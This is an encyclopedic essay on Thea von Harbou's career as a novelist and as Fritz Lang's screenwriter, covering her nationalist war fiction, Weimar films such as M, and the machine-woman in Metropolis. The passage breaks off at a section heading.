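# Thea von Harbou: novelist, screenwriter and Fritz Lang's collaborator

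## Actress and popular novelist, 1888–1919

Thea von Harbou (1888–1954) was a German novelist and screenwriter who started out as an actress. Her best-known work is *Metropolis*, Fritz Lang's 1927 science-fiction film, for which she wrote the script and a novel. She wrote or co-wrote Lang's German films from 1920 to 1933, was married to him for most of that time, and then continued as a highly paid screenwriter in Nazi Germany. She had already been publishing fiction for well over a decade when she sold her first script. In the foreword to Keiner's *Thea von Harbou* (2021), a collection of texts and interviews about her, the historian Udo Engbring-Romang ranks her among the most successful writers of the late German Empire and the years after it.

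The German Empire was a monarchy under Kaiser Wilhelm II, who came to the throne in the year of Harbou's birth. It collapsed in November 1918 with Germany's defeat in the First World War. The Weimar Republic, the democracy that replaced it, lasted until the Nazis took power in 1933. The German film industry grew up under both the Empire and the Republic. Ufa (Universum-Film AG), founded in 1917, became the largest film company in the country, and Harbou was its leading author for a long time.

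Harbou found her readers through serial novels. Newspapers and magazines printed these in instalments, and the book usually followed once the serial had made the title known. Each instalment had to leave readers wanting the next, so the form rewarded suspense and frequent plot twists. In *Thea von Harbou* (2013), a short biography for a Columbia University project on women in early film, Wagner argues that Harbou's familiarity with the twists of sensational fiction prepared her for silent cinema.

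### Early writing and the stage

Her parents struggled to farm a former manor at Tauperlitz, near Hof in Bavaria. They soon had to sell it, according to *Thea von Harbou*, a biographical essay from the Deutsches Filminstitut in Frankfurt. The family moved to the hills of Saxon Switzerland and then to Niederlössnitz, outside Dresden. At nine she was writing stories about cats, which regional newspapers printed. She was also a keen reader of Karl May, the hugely popular author of adventures in the American West and the Orient, and the Indian settings of some of her own novels bring him to mind.

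A volume of poems followed in 1902, when she was thirteen. According to *Thea von Harbou*, her entry in the German film database Filmportal, she published it herself. Reinhold Keiner, whose 2024 biography covers her life up to 1918, cites a Dresden imprint called Verlag des "Apollo". Both may be right if her family paid a small press to print it. In 1905, when she was sixteen, the Berlin newspaper *Deutsche Zeitung* serialised her first novel, *Wenn's Morgen wird* ("When Morning Comes"). She also wrote a good deal of short fiction, and in 2025 Keiner published a volume of her little-known novellas, sketches and humorous pieces from 1905 onwards.

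It is less certain how far she wrote for money. The Deutsches Filminstitut says she wrote out of passion but also to support her family, which had been poor since her father's death. Haag's encyclopedia entry, *von Harbou, Thea (1888–1954)*, likewise describes the family as aristocratic and financially unstable. The account that goes back to Patrick McGilligan's 1997 biography of Lang describes a more comfortable childhood, with private tutors, several languages, piano and violin, and a father who disapproved of her going on the stage. If her father was still alive to object in 1906, his death cannot explain a novel of 1905. The tutors and the poverty could belong to different years of her childhood, and Wagner gives roughly that account, in which a family of noble descent began to struggle and the daughter turned to fiction and the theatre. The safest reading seems to be that she had some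 need for money by her late teens.

She made her stage debut in 1906 at the Schauspielhaus in Düsseldorf, backed by Luise Dumont and Ferdinand Gregori, both established in the theatre. According to the Deutsches Filminstitut, she then had engagements in Weimar from 1908 to 1910, in Chemnitz from 1911 to 1913 and in Aachen for the 1913–14 season. Filmportal's end date of 1913 for Weimar is probably a mistake, because that engagement would then overlap with the whole of the one it lists in Chemnitz.

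Von Harbou said that she started out as a "dreadful" actress and later became "better to good". She was writing in a self-portrait for the publicity material for *Dr. Holl*, a film she wrote around 1950, when she was already a famous author and could joke about her acting. Haag finds that she worked hard at acting but had no significant success on the stage.

Sources give two reasons why she stopped acting. Filmportal credits the popularity of her books, above all *Die nach uns kommen* and *Der Krieg und die Frauen*, which let her write full time. The Deutsches Filminstitut points to the closing of the Aachen theatre. Both fit the dates, since the theatre closed in 1914, when one of her books was selling well. That September she married Rudolf Klein-Rogge, an actor and director she had met in Aachen, and the following year they moved to Nuremberg for his next engagement.

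### The war books

*Die nach uns kommen* ("Those Who Come After Us"), published in 1910, was her first real success as a novelist. Haag reports good reviews and healthy sales. *Der Krieg und die Frauen* ("War and Women"), a collection of novellas, made her name with a mass public. The Stuttgart publisher Cotta brought it out in 1913, a year before the war began. Binder, in *Zum Opfern bereit* ("Ready for Sacrifice"), a study of German women's fiction and poetry from the First World War, puts its print run at 100,000 copies by 1919. The Online Books Page's *More about Thea von Harbou*, a library list of digitised books, includes printings from 1914 and 1916, so Cotta was still reissuing it two years into the war.

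The period's bestselling women writers sold more than that. Hedwig Courths-Mahler's romance *Gib mich frei* (1912), for example, reached 402,000 copies, but her successful wartime novels had little or nothing to do with the war. Binder found that popular women writers who did take up the war nearly always sold fewer copies than usual, and singles out Harbou as the one who built a career on it. Harbou's novel *Die Flucht der Beate Hoyermann* ("The Flight of Beate Hoyermann", 1915) sold another 43,000 copies.

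Those readers mostly got a view of war that few other women were offering. Binder examined 98 volumes by 81 women and found that almost all treated war as an evil, even when they firmly supported the German side. Harbou was the exception. For her it was "a matter of temperament" whether a person met war with horror or enthusiasm, and the idea of war was "gigantic", simply "the greatest thing". (Binder takes these phrases partly from the opening pages of *Der Krieg und die Frauen* and partly from the novel *Beate Hoyermann*, so some may be a character's words.) Harbou was also one of the few whose books showed people sensing the war before it came. Most of the others described August 1914 as a complete surprise.

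"Die Fahne" ("The Flag"), a story in the 1913 collection, has the only woman in Binder's survey who takes up a weapon. Harbou let a woman fight at a time when her colleagues wrote about women who nursed or waited, but she set the scene in a colonial war overseas and had the woman shoot a colonised man.

*Der unsterbliche Acker* ("The Immortal Field", 1915) is subtitled "a war novel" and includes scenes at the front. Binder calls its combat scenes both realistic and absurd, though even that kind of realism was rare among these writers, none of whom described trench warfare or sustained shelling. The novel also deals with Belgium, where German troops had committed war crimes against civilians in 1914. Sixteen of the women in the study wrote about the subject, mostly by blaming the victims. Harbou went further than most by having Belgian civilians start murdering the Germans who live among them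 before the German army crosses the border, which makes the invasion seem something like a rescue.

Other books were aimed directly at women and young readers. *Deutsche Frauen* ("German Women", 1914) was subtitled "pictures of quiet heroism", and *Die junge Wacht am Rhein* (1915) was a war book for German youth. *Die deutsche Frau im Weltkrieg* ("The German Woman in the World War", 1916) offered "insights and prospects". According to the Deutsches Filminstitut, Harbou dedicated wartime fiction "to the German people" and appealed in it to the patriotism of women and young readers. McGilligan describes the novels as morale-boosters that called on women for sacrifice and duty. In women's war literature as a whole, according to Binder, a woman's greatest service was to give up her husband or son willingly. She was also expected to nurse the wounded, send the men off strengthened, and cry only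 at night into her pillow.

Wagner describes Harbou's books of these years as a blend of nationalist feeling and feminism, though calling them feminist is generous. Harbou plainly admired capable women and was one herself, earning her own living from her teens. But the women in her war books mostly use their strength to endure what the nation asks of them. Engbring-Romang describes her as emancipated in her own profession but opposed, in her works, to any move beyond women's traditional roles. The war made this opposition worse, even in someone as independent as Harbou, and Binder suggests this was because women could not stand beside men at the front, which hardened the old division of roles.

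Haag claims that the fierce nationalism and racism of the war books, presented in popular and entertaining form, made von Harbou a well-known figure on the extreme right before the Empire fell. The nationalism is beyond doubt, but her standing as a political figure, rather than a popular author with strong political views, depends on Haag's account. Some of Haag's other details are unreliable (the entry dates her marriage to Lang to around 1918, about four years too early).

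Binder leans towards conviction rather than business as the motive for these writers in general, since nobody forced them to take a political line and demand for war fiction was modest. Harbou's motive is harder to settle, because her war books did sell. But a love story would have sold better in 1915, and the war books fit what she wrote before and after.

### Adventure novels for Ullstein

In 1917 Harbou signed with Ullstein, a big Berlin publisher that also owned the *Berliner Illustrirte Zeitung*, a mass-circulation illustrated weekly. Ullstein could run a novel there before selling it as a book. According to the Deutsches Filminstitut, these advance printings had made Harbou known to a wide readership by the time she and Klein-Rogge moved to Berlin in 1918.

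The same essay links the contract to a new kind of story, light novels set in India, China and Russia, and counts *Die Flucht der Beate Hoyermann* among them. But that novel predates the contract. Binder dates it to 1915, gives its place of publication as Stuttgart and Berlin, as for her Cotta books, and describes it as an adventurous war novel. Harbou was therefore writing about distant places before she wrote for Ullstein, at first in a book that was also a war novel. Not everything she wrote for Ullstein was set abroad. *Der belagerte Tempel* ("The Besieged Temple", 1917) is about two unemployed stage actors who move to Berlin, and Wagner notes that Harbou used them to take up the move from theatre acting to film.

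Von Harbou's great success of this period was *Das indische Grabmal* ("The Indian Tomb"), which Ullstein published in 1918. The fabulously wealthy Maharajah of Eschnapur wants a tomb grander than the Taj Mahal and chooses a German architect, Michael Fürbringer, to build it. According to *Gruselding* (2007), a newspaper review of an audiobook version, an Indian yogi visits the architect and lures him to the East. According to FictionDB's *The Indian Tomb*, a catalogue entry for the 2016 English translation, the Maharajah kidnaps him. At the prince's labyrinthine palace, Fürbringer has unlimited means and a commission any architect would dream of, but then learns that the tomb is for a woman who is still alive. She has been unfaithful to the Maharajah, who plans to bury her alive in it. The architect eventually has to flee for his life.

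The plot builds suspense very well. The secret comes out only after the hero is trapped, and because the monument he came to build is tied to the crime, every advance in his work brings the killing closer. The novel also gave film-makers a palace, a prince, a holy man and a chase, and they filmed it three times, in 1921, 1938 and 1959. *Gruselding* calls it a bestseller and one of the most-filmed books in German popular fiction.

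The Indian novel is no guide to India, and the reviewer's first advice to listeners is not to treat it as one. Going by these summaries, Harbou's India exists to frighten and dazzle a European. An Indian prince is rich and cruel, an Indian holy man has uncanny powers, and the skilled professional, whose point of view the story takes, is German. FictionDB still promotes the book as a journey "into the heart of darkness" in a "sinister, dream-like India". The Deutsches Filminstitut sees Harbou's exotic settings and national myths as expressions of the same outlook, which it describes as German-nationalist and marked by racism and colonial fantasy. The earlier "Die Fahne" supports that reading, since its colony is a place where a German woman can prove herself at a native's expense. The Indian novel is more glamorous and less openly hostile, and it gives its prince a grand passion, but the country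 is still a backdrop for a German's adventure.

### The first film scripts

Popular novelists were useful to film producers, who needed plots and liked titles the public already knew. But silent films could present words only on intertitles, cards of printed text shown between shots, so a novelist who moved to the screen had to tell her stories with far fewer words.

Harbou wrote her first script in 1918 for the Eiko film company, which never made the film. In 1919 she adapted her own novella about a saint, *Die heilige Simplicia*, for the director and producer Joe May. This was her first script to be filmed, and the film came out in 1920.

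According to the usual story of how she got the job, Harbou heard that someone was planning to film her novella and stormed off to her publisher, and from there to May. After a long argument, May proposed that she write the script herself, because he thought she had talent. The Deutsches Filminstitut traces this story to an article by Hansjürgen Wille on how screenwriters had come to their trade. It appeared in the film magazine *Filmwelt* in February 1939, twenty years after the event, when Harbou was at the top of her profession. The quarrel may well have happened, but Harbou cannot have been quite the outsider discovered by accident that the anecdote describes. She had already written the Eiko script and, before that, a novel about stage actors turning to film.

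Wagner lists the film as lost. The Deutsches Filminstitut remarks that it presented its heroine as both a saint and an erotic object, a judgement that must rest on the novella or on contemporary reports. Harbou included the story in *Legenden* ("Legends"), which Ullstein published in 1920, the year the film reached the cinemas. May then took up *Das indische Grabmal*, and work on that script brought Harbou together with Fritz Lang.

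## How she wrote films, and what she contributed to Lang's

May assigned Lang to help Harbou turn *Das indische Grabmal* into a script and to work out the production details. Lang was a former painter from Vienna who had sold May two scripts during the war and had been directing since 1919. May directed the Indian film himself, but before it reached cinemas in 1921, Lang had filmed another Harbou script, *Das wandernde Bild* (1920). Lang and Harbou married in August 1922. *Fritz Lang* (Eisner, 1976), a study by a critic who was also his friend, includes a short autobiography in which Lang says that he wrote all his German scripts from then on with Harbou. He does not say how they divided the work.

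### From story to shooting script

Wagner notes that most of Harbou's film work consisted of adaptations, among them a novel by Gerhart Hauptmann and a tale by Theodor Storm. The Deutsches Filminstitut, drawing on Karin Bruns's 1995 study of her film projects, says she worked in an almost industrial way, taking commissions, rewriting other people's scripts and using the same material in more than one medium.

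Her own *Das indische Grabmal* had been a novel for some time before anyone tried to film it. For later films she wrote the novel and the script side by side, according to the Deutsches Filminstitut, whereas McGilligan says she developed screenplays into novels. Her practice may well have varied. She usually aimed to have the book in the shops when the film opened, though *Metropolis* was an exception. *Spione* ("Spies") was published as a book in 1928, and the film premiered in Berlin on 22 March that year. The Deutsches Filminstitut's *Spione*, a catalogue record for the script, lists it as an adaptation of her novel. That description is only partly accurate if she wrote the two together, though it presumably helped sales.

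Lang once wrote that a model screenplay had everything ready, down to the last intertitle, before shooting began. In a 1996 book on Harbou's two science-fiction films with Lang, Guntram Geser found that her scripts included precise editing instructions, such as dissolves (where one shot fades into the next), and directions for trick photography.

The train wreck in *Spione* is the best-known sample of her screenwriting. The spymaster Haghi stages a railway accident to kill the agent hunting him, known only as No. 326, who survives. Harbou wrote the sequence shot by shot and noted each significant gesture, so that its speed and the moment of discovery come across on the page. The Soviet director Vsevolod Pudovkin included an excerpt in his 1928 handbook on directing and scriptwriting. He thought that many literary people had trouble adapting to film, but that Harbou, who had made her name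 with serial novels, always focused on the camera and its possibilities rather than on psychology as a novel or play would. However, she had a connection to the book. Its German edition named her as a contributor and came from the publishing house of *Lichtbildbühne*, a Berlin film trade paper that had praised her before.

*M* (1931) was Lang's first sound film, so the script also had to set out the sound in advance. Hilde Guttmann, Harbou's secretary, said she had never seen a film manuscript to compare with it. They stuck two typewriter ribbons together, one black and red and the other blue, so that they could type action and camera work in black, dialogue in blue and synchronised sound in red.

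Because the script gave sound its own colour, anyone reading it could see where the sound diverged from the picture. Film-Kurier's *Problems in Sound Film Design* (1931) reports an interview from the week shooting began, in which Lang argued that a noise belongs in a film only if it matters to the action. The audience should hear footsteps, for example, when somebody on screen is waiting for an arrival. In a 1963 interview, which the website Weimar Cinema reprints in a dossier on *M*, he discussed the scenes in which the police and the underworld meet separately to plan how to catch the murderer. The film cuts between the meetings so that a criminal begins a sentence and a detective finishes it. Lang described this as his own idea, and it may have been, but it required someone to write the two meetings as a single conversation.

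### The silent films with Lang

Harbou and Lang share the script credit for *Der müde Tod* (*Destiny*, 1921), in which a young woman pleads with Death for her lover's life. The figure of Death probably owes more to Lang, who had written *Hilde Warren and Death* for May in 1917 and had then played Death in a film made from one of his own scenarios. Harbou was writing saints' legends at the time, so the subject suited them both. The Deutsches Filminstitut counts it among her early films on mystical and national subjects, and reports that critics of the day mostly found her material sentimental and trivial.

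For *Dr. Mabuse, der Spieler* ("Dr. Mabuse the Gambler", 1922) she adapted the work of Norbert Jacques, the novelist who had created Mabuse, a master criminal skilled in disguise and hypnosis. Wagner gives Harbou sole credit for the script, which filled two feature-length films and is set in a Germany of share swindles, gambling clubs and cocaine. Reviewing the film in May 1922, the critic Kurt Pinthus was struck by how much of the corruption and hysteria of the past few years it had condensed, and he credited this to "the director Lang". The film was a great success, and Lang and Harbou returned to Mabuse ten years later.

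*Die Nibelungen* (1924), again in two parts and credited to Harbou alone, retells the medieval German epic of the hero Siegfried, his murder, and the revenge of his widow Kriemhild at the court of the Huns. She dedicated it to the German people, as she did some of her war fiction. A companion volume, *Das Nibelungenbuch*, included texts by her and Lang.

Critics have accused the film of sorting people by race. The Deutsches Filminstitut describes Siegfried and Kriemhild as figures of light who stand for an ideal German type, while the Huns are barbarous, short and live in a hole. It follows Bruns in arguing that this anticipates Nazi racial theory. The conservative columnist Adolf Stein, who wrote as "Rumpelstilzchen", liked the contrast. He praised Harbou by name for deliberately holding up a Germanic ideal of beauty against critics who preferred Conrad Veidt and Charlie Chaplin. He also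 noted with approval that the word "German" never occurs in *Siegfried*, the first part.

Harbou's earlier books make it hard to treat the stereotypes as accidental. *Der unsterbliche Acker*, for example, had already divided its peoples much as the film does. But Lang also shaped how the Huns appeared on screen, since he directed the actors and approved how they looked. According to the Deutsches Filminstitut, he shared her nationalist outlook. Eisner and Siegfried Kracauer, the two most influential later critics of Weimar cinema, both found the racial and nationalist meaning in the finished film, not only in her text. The filmmakers had hoped for success abroad, especially in America, but the film did not achieve it.

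After *Metropolis*, Harbou and Lang returned to crime with *Spione*. Its villain, Haghi, clearly resembles Mabuse, but his business is international politics. The Humanities Institute's *Spies*, a set of notes on the film, links the shooting of a minister in the opening minutes to the political assassinations of the 1920s, and treats it as an example of Lang and Harbou's habit of borrowing from the news. In an ending typical of serial fiction, Haghi turns out to be leading another life as a music-hall clown, and when he sees the police waiting in the wings, he shoots himself on stage to laughter and applause. Kracauer thought the thriller senseless and blamed Harbou.

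*Frau im Mond* ("Woman in the Moon", 1929) was one of the biggest box-office successes of its time. Harbou wrote the story as both a novel and a script, drawing on the enthusiasm for rockets at the time. The science came from Hermann Oberth, the leading German-speaking rocket researcher, who worked with Lang on the film and whose experiments Ufa financed. The rocket is named after Harbou's heroine, Friede, a physics student who, like most of Harbou's heroines, is devoted and ready for sacrifice. Harbou put this kind of woman in her scripts so often, whatever the character's profession, that she was nicknamed "Lady Kitschener".

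### *M*

*M* was not based on a novel. A man who murders children terrifies Berlin, and both the police and the city's organised criminals, whose business the police raids are ruining, hunt him. The criminals catch him first and put him on trial. Writing in the *Berliner Volks-Zeitung* the day after the premiere, Harbou described a study so full of files, newspaper cuttings, murder posters and photographs that visitors might have thought they had stumbled into a murder chamber. She said that she and her husband had had the film in mind since the killing of a little girl called Hilde Zäpernick. McGilligan adds that Harbou was in regular contact with Berlin police headquarters and had access to the force's confidential publications. Lang said in 1963 that he had talked to detectives, psychiatrists and psychoanalysts.

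The idea of the criminals' manhunt seems to have come from Lang. In an article for *Die Filmwoche* he said that he took it from a newspaper report and feared that someone else would use it first. He had also noticed that every big murder case brought the same things, such as public panic, malicious denunciations and false confessions, all of which appear in the film.

It is less clear how much *M* owes to Peter Kürten, the Düsseldorf serial killer. Lang insisted in 1963 that he and von Harbou had finished the script before Kürten's arrest on 24 May 1930. *Weimar Cinema* dates the writing to the summer after the arrest. Lang may be right about the basic story, but the script seems not to have been finished by then, because the murderer's letter to a newspaper is dated 17 November 1930 on screen. Kürten also wrote boastful letters to the press.

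Harbou's clearest contribution is the concern for children. Lang said that the film's warning to mothers to watch their children more closely was particularly important to her. In her own article she went further, asking how men and women who worked all day in factories and offices could supervise their children, and concluding that everyone else had to share the responsibility. The murdered Elsie's mother is a washerwoman, a detail that fits this argument better than the closing warning does.

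The censors passed *M* without cuts, and both opening screenings on 11 May 1931 sold out. In Film-Kurier, Hans Feld called the script a miracle in which no passage was superfluous. Others objected that it made heroes of gangsters. In *Die Weltbühne*, the journalist Gabriele Tergit accused Lang and Harbou of exploiting horror for the box office three weeks after Kürten's trial. In the same issue, Rudolf Arnheim replied that critics who always demanded topical subjects were now complaining about one because they disliked Lang.

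Sources disagree about whether Harbou got any credit for writing *M*. Dana Stevens wrote in a 1993 article that she received none. That may be true of the on-screen titles, but the Berlin press knew she was involved, and a Berlin daily had published her article about "our new film". Critics in 1931 described her as anything from sole author to one member of a team. Hans Wollenberg of *Lichtbildbühne* treated the film as her work, one of the most creative of the year, which Lang had then staged perfectly. Heinz Pol, in the *Vossische Zeitung*, wrote of Lang "and his nine co-writers". Kracauer said that a "collective" had produced the story with Harbou's participation.

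### *Das Testament des Dr. Mabuse*

The producer Seymour Nebenzahl suggested the sequel, according to *The Testament of Dr. Mabuse*, a programme note from the Berkeley film archive BAMPFA. Mabuse goes mad at the end of the 1922 film. In the sequel he sits in an asylum and never speaks, but covers sheet after sheet with plans for a reign of terror. The asylum's director, Dr. Baum, falls under his influence and carries out the plans. Inspector Lohmann, the detective from *M*, pursues Baum.

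Lang later called the film an attack on Hitler, and said in a programme note for a 1943 New York showing that he had put the slogans of the Third Reich into the mouths of criminals. The film historian Tom Gunning, in *Revisiting Fritz Lang's The Testament of Dr. Mabuse*, accepts that the film shows insight into the roots of Nazi ideology and gives Harbou some of the credit, but suspects that neither she nor Lang was fully conscious of it. That seems fair. Lang made the claim in wartime, as an exile, about a script that Harbou had at least co-written, and his account leaves her out. If the slogans were deliberate, Harbou, who later joined the NSDAP, either helped to put them there or failed to recognise them.

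The Film Review Board banned the film on 29 March 1933, two months after the Nazis took power. Film scholars usually attribute the ban to the likeness between Mabuse's organisation and the Nazis' own. The film premiered in Vienna in May, but Germans could not see it in their own cinemas until 1950.

### Who wrote what

For a long time the usual view was that Lang, a director of genius, had turned his wife's kitsch into great images. Kracauer gave an early version of this view in his review of *Spione*. He regretted that such a talented director was artistically tied to Harbou, blamed her for the sensational content, and suggested that Lang had made the film to please her. Wagner sees in this both misogyny and evidence of how much power people thought Harbou had.

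Kracauer's explanation does not fit the facts well. Lang was interested in sensation before he worked with Harbou. By his own account he had grown up on Karl May, Jules Verne and books about the occult, and he made the adventure film *Die Spinnen* ("The Spiders") in 1919. Kracauer did not keep to his explanation either. Three years later, he found *M* too pompous and blamed Lang, who he said could not "let go of the Nibelungs".

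People who worked with Harbou describe something closer to an equal partnership. Erich Kettelhut, a designer on Lang's big productions, remembered her as "as much a creative force" as her husband and as the one who could find a compromise in the worst situations. During the long shoots of the early 1920s, when food was scarce, she also persuaded Ufa to pay for the crew's meals and helped peel the potatoes. Lang called her his "most important collaborator and assistant", though "assistant" makes her role sound somewhat subordinate.

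The films she wrote for other directors are better evidence of how she wrote, because Lang had nothing to do with them. For F. W. Murnau she wrote *Phantom* (1922), from Gerhart Hauptmann's novel, and *Die Finanzen des Großherzogs* (1924), and shared the script of *Der brennende Acker* (1922) with Willy Haas and Arthur Rosen. She co-wrote *Michael* (1924) with its Danish director, Carl Theodor Dreyer, and adapted Theodor Storm's *Zur Chronik von Grieshuus* (1925) for Arthur von Gerlach. *Lichtbildbühne* admired the way she balanced setting and psychology in *Phantom*. Haas, reviewing *Grieshuus*, called her "a wonderful dramaturgical technician" and told other scriptwriters to learn from its clear, continuous thread.

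Some of this praise came from a small circle. Haas had been her co-writer three years earlier, and Hans Wollenberg, the *Lichtbildbühne* critic who liked *Phantom*, later hailed *M*. But Haas also knew from experience what a script involved, and he admired her construction, which is a different skill from the eye for shots that Pudovkin picked out. A writer with both skills was doing a good part of the work that people later credited to Lang alone.

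Critics had some reason to trace the sentimentality in Lang's films to Harbou, since the Deutsches Filminstitut finds the same self-sacrificing women in her scripts for other directors. It is much harder to tell who contributed individual scenes. Murnau wrote his changes by hand into his scripts, including some by Harbou, so Eisner could see what he had altered. Eisner found no such changes in the final drafts of Lang's American films, although he always worked on a script before shooting. He probably did the same in Germany, working directly with Harbou.

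Later records understated Harbou's share of the work. Wagner found that the website of FIAF, the international federation of film archives, failed to credit her on a dozen films or parts of films that she had written, including *Der müde Tod*, *Spione* and both halves of *Die Nibelungen*. Lang had also gone uncredited early in his career, when he discovered at the first screening of a film he had scripted that Joe May's name was on it instead of his.

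### Separation and Lang's departure

The couple separated in 1931 but continued to work together, making *Das Testament des Dr. Mabuse* in 1932. They divorced in April 1933, and their collaboration ended when Lang emigrated. The story he told about leaving helped establish his reputation as the man who walked out on the Nazis and hers as the woman who stayed.

In Lang's version, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, summoned him after the ban and surprised him with an offer to run the German film industry. Hitler had seen *Metropolis* and decided that Lang was the man to make National Socialist films. The conversation lasted until half past two, by which time the banks had shut. Lang took what cash he had at home, caught a train that evening and arrived in Paris almost penniless.

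His passport contradicts the story's ending. Open Culture's *Fritz Lang Tells the Riveting Story of the Day He Met Joseph* (2015) quotes the film scholar Gösta Werner, who found from its stamps that Lang travelled abroad and returned to Berlin during the summer of 1933. Werner puts his final departure on 31 July, some four months after the supposed flight. Weimar Cinema's *1933*, a chronology of the year in German film, dates the meeting to 3 April. It has Lang leaving on 27 June to make *Liliom* in Paris, returning for four days in July to settle his finances, and leaving for good on 21 July. The ten-day difference between the final dates may just be a slip, and either date gave him plenty of time to withdraw his money. The Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Fritz Lang*, a short biography from the German national library, also finds no indication that he left in a hurry.

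It is harder to tell whether Goebbels made the offer. Werner found no mention of Lang in Goebbels's detailed diary for 1933, but still thought the offer highly probable. The Weimar Cinema chronology reports it as fact, while Gunning points out that nobody has ever verified it. Goebbels may well have said something flattering to a famous director, and Lang could have embellished it over the years.

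Lang had good reasons to leave in any case. He had quarrelled with Ufa for years, the government had just banned his film, and his mother was of Jewish descent. On 28 June, the day after he set off to make *Liliom*, the propaganda ministry decreed that only people of German descent could work on German films, unless the minister made an exception. Lang reached New York on 12 June 1934. By then Harbou had begun directing films of her own in Berlin.

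## Metropolis and its machine-woman

*Metropolis* was von Harbou's largest project with Lang. It is set in a giant city whose rulers live in towers while the workers who run its machines live underground. Freder, the son of the city's ruler, Joh Fredersen, falls in love with Maria, who preaches patience to the workers, and he takes a worker's place at a machine. Fredersen then has the inventor Rotwang give Maria's face to an artificial woman, who stirs the workers into a revolt that floods their own homes.

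### From scenario to book

The story of the film was under way before Lang went to America in October 1924, although he later traced the film to his first sight of the New York skyline that year. Weimar Cinema dates the couple's first plans to 1923. According to *Metropolis*, a page about the novel on a website devoted to the film, they probably developed the scenario in the second half of that year, as von Harbou was finishing *Die Nibelungen*. The script was taking shape by early 1924, and the public heard of the project in June. New York may well have changed how the film's city looked, since Lang worked on the visual side after his return.

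Shooting lasted from 22 May 1925 to 30 October 1926, and the couple revised the script throughout. The set designer Otto Hunte recalled knowing from his first skim of von Harbou's manuscript that the film would outdo everything he had built before. Preparations alone took as long as all the work on both parts of *Die Nibelungen*.

The novel is harder to date. It ran as a serial in the *Illustriertes Blatt*, a supplement to the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, in 1925 according to Weimar Cinema and in 1926 according to other accounts. The later date seems more likely, because serials normally ran shortly before the book, and the Berlin publisher Scherl published the book at the end of 1926. Von Harbou usually released the book and film together, and this time they came out only a few weeks apart, with signed copies available at the film's premiere on 10 January 1927. Evelyn Gerstein, reviewing the film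 for *The Nation*, believed that von Harbou had written the novel first and then adapted it. A scenario existed by 1924, which makes that doubtful, though it is unclear when she finished the novel.

The year 2026, when many people believe the story takes place, comes from publicity and later blurbs, including one in the American Ace edition, and apparently not from the novel itself. In her foreword to *Metropolis* (von Harbou, 1927), as it appears in the first English edition, von Harbou wrote that the book was "not of to-day or of the future" and told "of no place". Reviewers of the film guessed dates ranging from 2000 to 3000.

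### What Fredersen orders and what Rotwang builds

Early in the novel, Freder begs his father to help the men at the machines. Fredersen answers that the men wear out quickly because the "human material" is deficient, and that a substitute will have to be found if the supply ever fails. Freder asks him to make sure that any machine-man has no face, or one that always smiles, because he has just seen his own face on every worker.

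Fredersen has already ordered machine-men from Rotwang, but Rotwang shows him a woman. Fredersen objects that he wanted workers and "no plaything", and Rotwang replies that she is a tool, faultless and completely obedient. He suggests sending her among the Gothics, a religious sect that opposes Fredersen, while they are kneeling in prayer. Rotwang therefore thinks of using her against a hostile crowd before Fredersen does.

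Von Harbou gives the machine-woman a body like crystal, with silver bones showing through, and skin so cold that it burns. She has no face yet. Rotwang calls her Futura or Parody and shows off her obedience by having her hand over a paper, laugh and see Fredersen to the door. Some of her behaviour is harder to explain. She topples towards Fredersen, and Rotwang blames her temperament. At the door she grips Fredersen's hand and asks him to give her a face soon. Rotwang may be prompting her, since his voice follows them through the house, but he also seems unsure of his control. He has put off finishing her because "completion means setting free".

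Rotwang has his own reasons to hate his client, Fredersen. He loved a woman named Hel, who left him for Fredersen and died after giving birth to Freder. In the film he builds the machine to bring Hel back, as Fred Hildenbrandt explained in the *Berliner Tageblatt* after the premiere. In the novel he keeps a stone head of Hel in his house, but gives no such reason when he presents the machine.

The machine-woman gets Maria's face because Freder loves Maria. Fredersen and Rotwang hide in the catacombs below the city, where they hear Maria preach and then see Freder kiss her. Fredersen tells Rotwang to model the machine on her, because at this point he is more worried about losing his son than about any uprising.

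In the novel, Rotwang makes the robot look like Maria by locking her up and studying her like a portrait sculptor. He calls himself a bungler and complains that he cannot finish without seeing her smile and cry. The machine responds with a tinkling laugh, though nobody has told it to. The film replaces this slow work with a spectacular scene in which rings of electricity transfer Maria's likeness to the robot. H. G. Wells, who hated the film, asked why Rotwang did not simply make a robot that looked like her.

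### What the false Maria does

Freder, locked in Rotwang's house, first sees her with her new face through a window as she crosses the street, and he takes her for Maria. He breaks out, finds her in his father's arms and tries to strangle his father, who then tells him that no woman was ever in the room. Next she dances for wealthy guests at a house beside Rotwang's, and couples who loved each other begin to hate each other. A young man falls dangerously ill with longing for her. When his father begs her to save his son, she replies that he has no son. The father realises what she means, his wife confesses to an old affair, and the young man, who has overheard them, kills himself.

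Von Harbou doesn't mention anyone ordering the machine to do any of this. The host at the dance is an old man who shakes hands with nobody, and he could be Rotwang, who has a metal hand. But his being the host would not explain how the machine knows the family's secret. These episodes are the best evidence that she acts for herself, though Freder hears about them from a frightened friend who half believes she is a spirit.

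The machine-woman's main task, inciting the workers, is much clearer. Rotwang tells the captive Maria that he has sent her double to them, and that Fredersen now wants a decision instead of peace. "The mouth of Joh Fredersen speaks from out it," he says. In the catacombs the double asks the workers who drinks wine and who drinks water, who wears silk and who wears linen, until they shout the answers. She tells them that they are food for the machines and should kill the machines. Much of her complaint is true, and Freder has already made it to his father. Freder shouts that she cannot be Maria, who preaches peace. She points him out as Fredersen's son, and a worker named Georgi dies shielding him from a knife.

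The crowd moves on to the machines. According to the chapter summaries in the website's comparison of novel and film, the foreman, Grot, defends the central Heart Machine until Fredersen tells him to let the mob destroy it. Fredersen later tells Freder that he started the destruction so that his son could save the city. Water rises in the workers' city, and Maria and Freder lead the children out. Outside the cathedral, the mob captures the false Maria and burns her while Freder, who has come to save the woman he loves, looks on.

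In the novel, the machine-woman mostly obeys Fredersen. He wants an uprising and she incites one, though she may add some cruelty of her own. The workers burn her, but Fredersen, who used her, is reconciled with his son.

The film left its first reviewers less certain why the robot preaches revolution. Iris Barry, in *The Spectator*, understood that the robot was supposed to preach submission, and concluded that even a little humanity would make a machine capable of disobedience. Wells thought Fredersen had wanted the revolt all along. A critic signing as R. A. in the Communist paper *Die Rote Fahne*, who had seen the Berlin version, wrote that Rotwang only pretends to go along with Fredersen and secretly plans to destroy his son and his work. If so, the robot disobeys Fredersen because she is obeying Rotwang. Barry had reviewed a shortened version that cut Hel, and with her Rotwang's motive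 for revenge.

### Hungry and jealous machines

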